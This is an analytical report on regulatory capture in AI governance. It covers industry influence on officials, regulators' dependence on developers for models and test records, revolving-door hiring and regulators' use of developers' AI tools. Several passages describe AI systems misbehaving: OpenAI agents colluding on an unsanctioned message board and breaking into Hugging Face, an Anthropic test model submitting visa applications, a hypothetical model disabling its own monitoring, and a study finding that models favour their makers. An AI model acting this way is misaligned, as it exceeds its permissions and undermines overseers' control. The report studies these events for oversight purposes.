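The clearest signs of deference date from 2023. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* recounts that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demonstrated ChatGPT to members of Congress before testifying in the Senate, many reacted as if they had seen a magic show. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy invited Altman to "tell us what rules to implement". That September, 13 of the 22 reported attendees at a closed Senate meeting on AI regulation were technology chief executives. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts,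 seven of whom named status as a channel of industry influence.

Officials who defer to industry in public don't always do so in the work that follows. Chief executives dominated the news from the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, and some people feared that talk of human extinction would take over. But according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the closed sessions mostly converged on nearer-term harms. In 100 articles about four policy events, including Bletchley, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of corporate capture. This suggests that attempts at influence are common, but it doesn't show how often they changed an official's mind.

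If cognitive capture occurs, policymakers should tend to adopt the industry's terms. Developers call their most capable models "frontier" models, and the declaration that 28 governments signed at Bletchley used the same word. A month later, as Lawfare notes, EU negotiators chose "systemic risk", a phrase better known from banking, for a similar category. Shared terms are weak evidence of capture, because regulators need some name for what they regulate.

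Adopting an industry term matters more when officials also adopt a claim that comes with it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point to documents from the European Parliament's archive unit about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles with feedback from other AI models. The documents said that the method "ensures" the AI follows the rules, but training can only make that more likely.

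The label "open source" has legal consequences. Google urged the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. Meta calls its Llama models open source, and several news outlets have repeated the description, though critics dispute it. If regulators also adopted it, Meta could face lighter duties without being as transparent as the term suggests. The exemption also helps universities and hobbyists who give their software away, so its existence does not show capture.

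Risk categories are harder to interpret. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and government testing bodies look for several of the same dangers. Officials may have copied the companies' list, but governments have their own reasons to worry about biological weapons. Critics focus more on what the list omits. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from well-documented harms and human rights violations, and that the proposed safety methods come mostly from technology companies.

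### Two readings of the safety community's ties

Many of the people who warn governments about advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it or receive funding from them. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has funded university staff to design tests for language models.

One reading is that these ties bring the companies' view into government. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in a well-known story about regulation. The Baptists campaigned for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban, welcomed the respectable support. On this account, safety advocates can be sincere and still serve incumbents' interests.

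The other reading is that the same ties brought governments warnings that companies would not have chosen to give. The fight over SB 1047 supports this reading. The 2024 California bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that industry-centred expertise had been leading the US government's approach to AI, but also records that large parts of the industry fought the bill hard. If safety advocates had only been passing on the companies' wishes, the companies would have had little reason to resist. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and the governor vetoed it.

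Yew and Judge reconcile the two readings by suggesting that companies may welcome talk of safety as long as it leads to voluntary measures. Their main example is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Developers promise in their safety frameworks to add protections once a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on. But when they face possible legislation, they stress that the science is young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023 when it urged the US government to help improve the tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason in 2024 for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Improving the science then becomes the priority, companies help pay for it, and the results make their voluntary frameworks more credible.

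Yew and Judge allow that the safety methods may give real protection. The science may also be immature. A company can consistently rely on an immature test in its own framework while opposing a law that requires it, because a framework is easier to correct than a statute. Its position is much weaker if it cites a test as proof that a model is safe, then cites the same test's immaturity to resist a duty to run it. The argument that the science is immature has not prevented binding rules permanently, since the EU and California now have them.

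In the abstract of *AI safety and regulatory capture*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Metcalf (2025) argues more broadly that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and he asks for caution. But a field can be easy to capture and still badly need rules. Metcalf describes capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, which fits deliberate self-enrichment better than the slow drift in outlook that Buiter and Kwak describe.

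The Trump administration's change of mind about AI oversight suggests that officials can also respond to evidence. In June 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from the name of the federal testing centre, and the commerce secretary complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was planning for the centre to review new models. By then the National Security Agency was using one of those models to search Microsoft's products for security flaws. The agency could see the model's abilities for itself, so it didn't have to rely on the developer's account of the danger.

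## Relying on AI developers for technical knowledge

The National Security Agency (NSA) could judge a model's hacking skills by using it, but using a model reveals little about how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found or what the next model will be able to do. Officials normally have to get this information from the developer. European Union officials can now demand much of it, while US federal and UK officials mostly have to rely on developers to share it voluntarily.

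### What an overseer needs to know

Once a model is on sale, a regulator with skilled staff can start testing it without permission. But the public version has safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. The difference matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards. Unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download and alter, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

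Training is harder to see from outside. The developer knows what data it used and which behaviour it rewarded. It can also check whether the training data included the questions in a safety test. If it did, a good score means little. The developer also knows the results of its own tests, including unpublished ones. It can truthfully report that a model passed one version of a test and leave out that it failed four others.

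An unreleased model can do harm, and outsiders may not know it exists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

The European AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but its power over unreleased models is less certain. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported under the Act but that future incidents may not have to be.

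The American testing centre, CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute have no comparable power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of safety evidence before release.

The US government's testers have no general right to inspect AI models. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The threat of another such order gives developers a reason to cooperate with testers, so "voluntary" access may be less optional than it sounds. But if officials cannot demand a model's test results, they may not know when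 to order a suspension.

### What American developers share

CAISI's agreements with AI developers let it test models in ways the public cannot. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part. The agreements also support "information-sharing", but NIST does not say whether that includes training methods or the developers' own test results.

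The public learns much less about the models tested than NIST does. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. NIST has since renegotiated the agreements, but in its announcement it did not commit to publishing results, and it described developers' product improvements as voluntary. If testers find a flaw and the developer doesn't fix it, the public may never find out.

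Secrecy also makes capture harder to detect. ABC News reports that some critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House fear officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Published evaluations would help settle which view is right, because readers could compare the centre's findings with independent researchers' findings on the same model.

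President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route to access, in which the NSA has a leading role. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to the access, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence.

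DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In economic models of advice, when a company could have disclosed its evidence but stays silent, a regulator can infer that the evidence is unfavorable. Officials may be able to make a similar inference here, but the public can't, because it doesn't know which companies have refused.

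The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Its second criticism is more relevant to capture because it concerns industry influence, while the first concerns the government. Developers help the government select the trusted partners who get early access, and there are no public criteria for the choice. Outsiders therefore could not tell if a developer favoured its best customers over the hospitals and utilities that most need to fix their software.

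The Congressional Research Service says companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. It also sees gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### How Britain lost access to a model

Since 2023, leading developers have let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities and notes that safety non-profits across the world have adopted the institute's testing tools. The institute therefore has considerable in-house capacity to design and run tests without a developer's help, but it still depends on the developer's goodwill for access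 to the model.

Goodwill did not secure the UK AI Security Institute access to every new model in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first because "they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

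*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House dropped the request within weeks. Developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House, but they were still not obliged to.

The episode clearly shows dependence, but it is a poor example of capture. Britain lost access to a model because a foreign government had asked for a delay, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted one. The company said publicly that it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

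The same weakness could lead to capture, because a tester has a reason to be tactful in its reports if the company can refuse it access in the future. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that the institute softened or held back a finding, and that it did so for fear of losing access.

In October, Britain's government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

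### Who can investigate an incident

Investigators trying to reconstruct what a model did usually need records held by its developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it needed OpenAI's consent to see internal material. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not dictate them. But a company can still limit how far an investigation goes when investigators need its consent to see the records.

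After an incident at Anthropic, the State Department could independently check only part of what the company reported. On 8 October, Anthropic told the department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and one in May. The department could check its own systems, and an official said that it had processed none of the applications and that no agency systems had been compromised. Anthropic also told the White House's AI task force that the activity had stopped. The department's records could confirm this only for its own website, and Anthropic's public report did not name the systems affected.

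The task force responded that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Even a well-enforced reporting duty would depend on the developer noticing the incident.

### How too much information can disable a regulator

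A company can also defeat scrutiny by supplying too much information. The law professor Wendy Wagner described this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), an article about how American agencies make rules. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. Other writers now use "information capture" more broadly, to include withholding and selecting information.

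Participants can overwhelm an American agency with information because it must consider the comments it receives before it issues a final rule. Adding a page takes the sender almost no effort, but officials have to read it, and a court may later ask whether they took it into account. The "filter failure" in Wagner's title is that nothing in this procedure makes participants choose what matters.

Suppose an agency asks a developer for its safety tests and receives 30,000 pages. Ten analysts, each reading 50 pages a day, would need 60 working days, or about three months, to read them all. A table on page 21,408 shows that the model disabled its own monitoring in one run out of nine. If the agency has to decide within a month, it will probably do so without seeing the table. A consumer group with two analysts would need more than a year, so it is likely to give up, and the agency loses a reader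 who might have pointed out the table.

When a developer discloses more documents than officials can review, the result resembles secrecy but is harder to object to. The developer has withheld nothing, so officials cannot treat a gap in the evidence as a warning. They may end up asking the developer for a summary, which lets the company choose what they see. A legal power to compel documents is the obvious remedy for secrecy, but it can make this problem worse if officials use it to ask for everything.

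A company may send a regulator a large file in good faith, because complete test logs are long and the regulator needs them to check the company's summary. This becomes capture only if the company uses the volume to get a worse rule than a better-informed agency would have written.

### Evidence on how companies inform regulators

Wei and colleagues count information management and information overload among the ways industry influences policy. They define the first as selectively sharing, withholding or misrepresenting information, and the second as flooding officials with material that supports the industry's view. Information management came up in nine of their 17 interviews with experts on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academics in ten.

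These figures show how many experts mentioned a tactic, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The experts came from universities, government and civil society, with none from companies, and the study dates from 2024, before the current American arrangements. Still, people close to policymaking are among the few who could notice information management, because withholding information leaves no public trace.

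In an AI Accountability Lab study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues counted 249 cases of corporate capture in news coverage of the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international summits. They sorted the cases using 27 patterns drawn from earlier literature and media reports. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", mainly claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

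That is a useful record of what journalists reported, but the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an instance. A chief executive who says that a rule would slow innovation is making an argument that may be correct. It counts as capture only if it led to a bad policy, which a news article seldom establishes. Breaking copyright law is different, since a company can do that without influencing any official. The articles also come from periods when lobbying was especially newsworthy, so they can't show how common it usually is.

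Tran and colleagues examined a more direct record, public comments on American AI proposals. They estimated that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. This is not what we would expect if companies were using comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material.

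About half of the business submissions in the AI comments contained a self-citation, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. By contrast, an earlier study of public health consultations had found that food companies relied on their own evidence more than other participants did.

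Industry comments look better sourced when trade associations are included. The associations cited nearly seven sources in a comment of typical length, and the difference between them and universities could be due to chance. They cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the documented legal case.

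These results are evidence against the idea that companies dominate what officials know by submitting large amounts of cited research. They are much weaker evidence on whether companies withhold information. A company that was managing information in Wei and colleagues' sense would submit a thin comment with few sources, as the typical business did. Most of the agenda-setting that the experts described, and the public arguments that Birhane and colleagues counted, would also happen outside the comment process, often before an agency had proposed anything.

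The study is also an imperfect test of Wagner's theory. She was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes one of the main ways a company could send more. Tran and colleagues also left out spreadsheets and attached reports, where bulky technical data would normally be, though this probably matters little because only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. A bigger problem is that "business" covers every kind of company that commented, so a handful of frontier developers could behave quite differently from the rest without changing the average much.

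None of these studies measured whether the rules changed. Wei and colleagues collected opinions about influence, Birhane and colleagues counted reports of it, and Tran and colleagues examined what agencies received. Many of the proposals in the comment study have not yet led to any regulation, so there was no outcome to compare. Research on other American rules offers only a rough guide. The studies that found business has disproportionate influence contradict earlier ones, which had less data, and computational studies of large comment collections have found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the final rules.

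CAISSI's draft guidance, now open for comment, is voluntary but will still allow a more direct test. Researchers will be able to compare the draft with the final text and check which changes developers had asked for, and whether those changes rested on facts only a developer could have supplied. They would then have to judge whether each change made the guidance better or worse. It will be much harder to find out what developers told officials in private before the draft was released.

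## Hiring from AI developers and leaving to join them

A regulator that obtains a developer's test records still needs staff who can understand them, and many of the people with that skill learned it at a developer. Regulators therefore recruit from the companies they oversee, and the companies recruit from regulators, a two-way movement that researchers call the revolving door. A regulator that cannot fill its technical posts any other way depends on developers for staff. This dependence leads to capture only if the people who move make decisions that favour the industry at the public's expense.

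### A small pool and a large pay gap

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so few people have done so. Universities produce many capable researchers, and testers can learn a lot from models that anyone can download. But someone who has worked at a developer is more likely to know how the company monitors its best systems, which records it keeps and which of its tests are weak.

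Britain's AI Security Institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advertisement for researchers who look for ways around models' safeguards. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The institute uses a separate pay scale from other government technology jobs, and at the top grade nearly half of the pay is a technical allowance. With the employer's pension contribution, a top-grade post is worth about £167,000, or somewhat over $200,000.

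Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in a single quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is almost $1.3 million a year, about six times the top British package. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic figure is the company's cost, averaged across every kind of job. Still, at that rate, the entire $10 million annual budget of the American testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), would cover fewer than eight people.

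Shares widen the gap further. Around the time of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average of about $44 million each is a poor guide to what an official joining now could expect, because it includes early hires who joined when the company was worth far less. At least 400 of them stood to be worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

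Wealth on this scale can also help regulators recruit. Someone who has sold $40 million of shares can accept a salary of £145,000 without hardship. But if she keeps any remaining shares, her decisions in government may affect her own fortune.

### Moves into and out of government

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic,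 which had clashed with the administration.

If The Hill is right, Burns lost the job because of his time in industry, but the administration objected to one company with which it was in dispute, not to the risk of capture. Fall resigned in July, though a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary.

Elizabeth Kelly moved from government to an AI developer. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, she oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), and Anthropic later hired her to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. These events do not show that she favoured the company, and the agreements gave the government access that it had no legal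 power to demand.

American ethics rules apply both to officials who come from companies and to those who leave to join them. Officials normally may not work on a matter that affects a company if they own its shares or are negotiating for a job there. New officials generally have to stay out of matters that involve an employer they left within the past year. For one year after leaving, senior officials may not appear before their old agency for a client, but they may still be able to advise a new employer behind the scenes, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight notes in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

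The rule on former employers is awkward for a body that oversees only a handful of companies. If a testing centre deals mainly with five developers, a director who has just left one of them must hand over about a fifth of her work. The centre may also lose her advice on the company she knows best.

### What the hope of a job could do

An official who hopes to join a company might go easy on it to win favour. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the rent-seeking hypothesis. She might instead be strict and skilful to show what she could do for an employer, which the paper calls the human capital hypothesis. Researchers who study banks call a similar idea "regulatory schooling", because people learn skills at the regulator that industry will later pay for.

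Whether the prospect of a company job makes regulators stricter or more lenient should depend on why the company hires them. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, regulators can build up either technical expertise or connections inside the agency. Regulators who hope to be hired for their expertise have a reason to enforce the rules well, but if the company hires for connections, they have a reason to be lenient.

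A wide pay gap strengthens both motives. Suppose a job at a developer would pay an official an extra $1 million a year for four years, and her handling of one case could raise her chance of an offer from 10% to 15%. That increase is worth 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, which is about a year's pay at the top of the British scale. It is worth the same whether the developer is impressed that she found a dangerous flaw or grateful that she overlooked one, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict whether she will be strict or lenient.

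Officials who come from industry may be loyal to former colleagues or find their arguments easier to trust, but they may also know where to look for problems.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence of leniency toward a future employer comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

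Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower figure, about eight extra patents per 100 applications, comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner is overall and how successful each firm is with other examiners. Firms could not easily have steered their applications to a friendly examiner, because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialised unit.

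An examiner might also admire a firm, approve its applications for that reason and later join it, without having a job in mind at the time. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that admiration would not explain. Examiners were also lenient toward other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which might also have hired them. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left the patent office favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to take a job, but examiners who stayed did not.

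The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often on average, and researchers commonly use citations to measure quality. The study thus has evidence on both conditions for capture, industry influence and harm to the public. It doesn't show intent by the firms, which the stricter definition of capture requires. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

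The pay gap in this case was small by AI standards. After two years, an examiner typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000 in 2024 terms, while a newly qualified patent attorney could start at up to $160,000.

### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

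In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won more than their colleagues. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who went to firms with a middling amount of such work, those who went to firms at the 75th percentile won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

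Able lawyers may simply win more and receive more job offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience and found no similar toughness among lawyers who left for firms without an SEC specialism. The distinction matters little to the public, since the agency got tough enforcement either way.

Some outcomes were weaker, however, when a lawyer who later joined a specialist firm had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm had many former SEC staff. Connections should be most valuable in those settings. In a smaller dataset, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

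The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded the agency not to file one. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. deHaan and colleagues tested for the problem indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage. They reasoned that the SEC has less freedom to drop these cases, so any leniency should appear in the charges and penalties, but they found none.

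*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared job moves with how strictly regulators in different US states enforced the rules. More people left regulation when enforcement was intense, and even more joined it. This fits regulatory schooling, because a bank under pressure has more use for someone who knows the rules. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is lax.

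The schooling explanation eases the concern that regulators will be too lenient, but it also gives officials some reason to prefer complicated rules, because they will later sell their knowledge of them. Regulators also lose the people they train. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

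### Why the results differ

The three studies can all be right, partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her. Lucca and colleagues measured flows of workers across whole states, which would not reveal one supervisor's leniency toward one bank. In the SEC study, the future employer was a law firm that may have had no connection to the case. An SEC lawyer could be harsh in most cases and still go easy on the clients of a firm she hoped to join.

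The jobs also reward different behaviour. A patent examiner's decisions usually get little review from a busy manager. If she grants a weak patent, the applicant is pleased and hardly anyone else notices. An SEC lawyer brings public cases against skilled opponents, some of whom may later want to hire her. Being tough shows them how good she is, whereas a tough patent examiner may only annoy the firm.

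The evidence is mixed even for a single agency. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), written after the study of the SEC's trial lawyers appeared, calls the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door has weakened the agency.

### How much carries over to AI

The British institute shares its red team's findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so a tester who breaks through a safeguard, like a prosecutor who wins a case, shows her skill to companies that might hire her. Developers employ people to find such flaws before criminals do. For these testers, the human capital hypothesis, that the prospect of a job encourages rigorous work, is at least as plausible as the idea that it encourages leniency. The incentive to be rigorous doesn't depend on the public seeing the results.

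Officials who decide what to do about a flaw are more like the patent examiner, especially if few colleagues check their work. Suppose an official at the European AI Office must choose between ordering a developer to fix a model and sending it a polite letter. When hiring, the developer may value the letter more than her legal skill, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence will struggle to tell whether the letter was too mild.

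The small number of employers could make the problem worse. Patent examiners did not know which firms would have vacancies, and they were lenient toward several firms where they might have worked. An AI official may be considering jobs at only a handful of developers, which make up most of the industry she oversees. But the developers are also rivals, so a harsh decision about one won't necessarily hurt her chances with another. Universities and non-profits also hire people with her skills, and often choose them for their independence.

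The three studies cover nothing closely comparable to large shareholdings. An examiner who favoured a law firm could hope for a better-paid job, but an official who still owns a developer's shares would profit from a lenient decision without changing jobs. The AI Accountability Lab lists officials' ownership of shares in companies they regulate among the forms of influence it found. This conflict is easier to remove if the company is publicly listed, because the official can sell the shares quickly, whereas shares in a private company may be hard to sell.

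However, former employees are not always loyal to their old employers. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, then warned publicly that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings within about a week of each other in February 2026. People who leave a developer for a much lower government salary may be unusually worried about the technology, so a regulator that refused to hire from industry could turn away some of the industry's best-informed critics. But people who speak out may not be typical of those who leave quietly.

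No study has yet measured how the revolving door affects decisions in AI oversight. Wei and colleagues include it among 15 ways industry can influence policy, and the AI Accountability Lab found reports of former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies. Neither compares officials' decisions with their later careers.

The main obstacle is that CAISI has done only dozens of evaluations, while the patent study needed a million applications, of which only 7% went to examiners who later moved into private practice. If CAISI published its evaluations and named the lead evaluators, a researcher could still check whether it was more lenient than independent testers in cases where a lead evaluator later joined the developer.

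## Using AI tools supplied by AI developers

An agency that cannot hire enough specialists can use an AI model for some of their work, and the most capable models come from frontier developers. The risk of capture depends partly on whether the agency regulates its supplier. When the FDA uses a chatbot to help review a new medicine, the chatbot's maker normally has no stake in the answer. But if the European AI Office used ChatGPT to summarise OpenAI's safety tests, OpenAI would have a stake in the summary.

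Some agencies regulate the companies that supply their AI tools. Google sells watches with heart-monitoring features that need the FDA's clearance, so the FDA regulates a small part of the company whose model it now uses. An agency can also depend on a supplier it has no authority over. That dependence makes the agency fragile, but it is a less direct route to capture because the supplier gains little from the agency's decisions.

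### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's AI model. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December, and one recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. Complex rules can take months or years to write and revise, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft.

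The 80% to 90% figure is a presenter's estimate, and the demonstration did little to support it. Gemini turned a topic from the audience into what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. Much of the rest is the preamble, where the agency explains its reasons. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what preambles contain as "word salad". But American law requires agencies to reach their rules by reasoned decisions, and courts look for the reasoning in the preamble. If a model writes the reasons after officials have made up their minds, the notice may describe an analysis that nobody carried out.

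The department also had fewer people to catch mistakes. Since President Trump's return to office, its staff of 57,000 had shrunk by nearly 4,000, including more than 100 attorneys. One employee understood the presenter to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". According to meeting notes, Zerzan said, "We want good enough," and spoke of "flooding the zone". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. But the plan may have been less ambitious than it sounded. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, which one of them called marketing.

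At that stage the department did not depend on Gemini, because it had written rules for decades without the model. It would become dependent if it kept losing lawyers until it could meet its deadlines only with the model's help.

Google may have an interest in some of the department's rules because its sister company Waymo runs driverless taxis, which the department's road safety agency regulates. If officials used Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, the parent company, Alphabet, would own both the drafting tool and a business subject to the rule. This conflict of interest is an inference from ownership. ProPublica's article does not mention Waymo or suggest that Google tried to influence any rule, and the one AI-drafted rule it describes concerns aviation.

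A draft could be slanted by what it omits, without containing a false statement. For example, a draft rule on reporting driverless-car accidents might require a report whenever an airbag opens but not when a car blocks a fire engine. A proofreader could miss this omission because proofreading only checks the words on the page. An official who had spent months on the subject would be more likely to notice it.

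### Whether models favour their makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. The researchers checked whether these judges favoured their own makers' models and found no sign of it. They had registered their hypotheses and method in advance.

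A company's models may describe it favourably because its scandals are unusually mild, or because the models describe every company favourably. To separate favouritism from these effects, Finke and Casper compared each company's models with rival models on the same stories. Suppose Claude's answers about Anthropic scored 0.10 higher than its answers about other companies, and rival models' answers about Anthropic scored 0.06 higher than their answers about others. Only the remaining 0.04 would count as favouritism.

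| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

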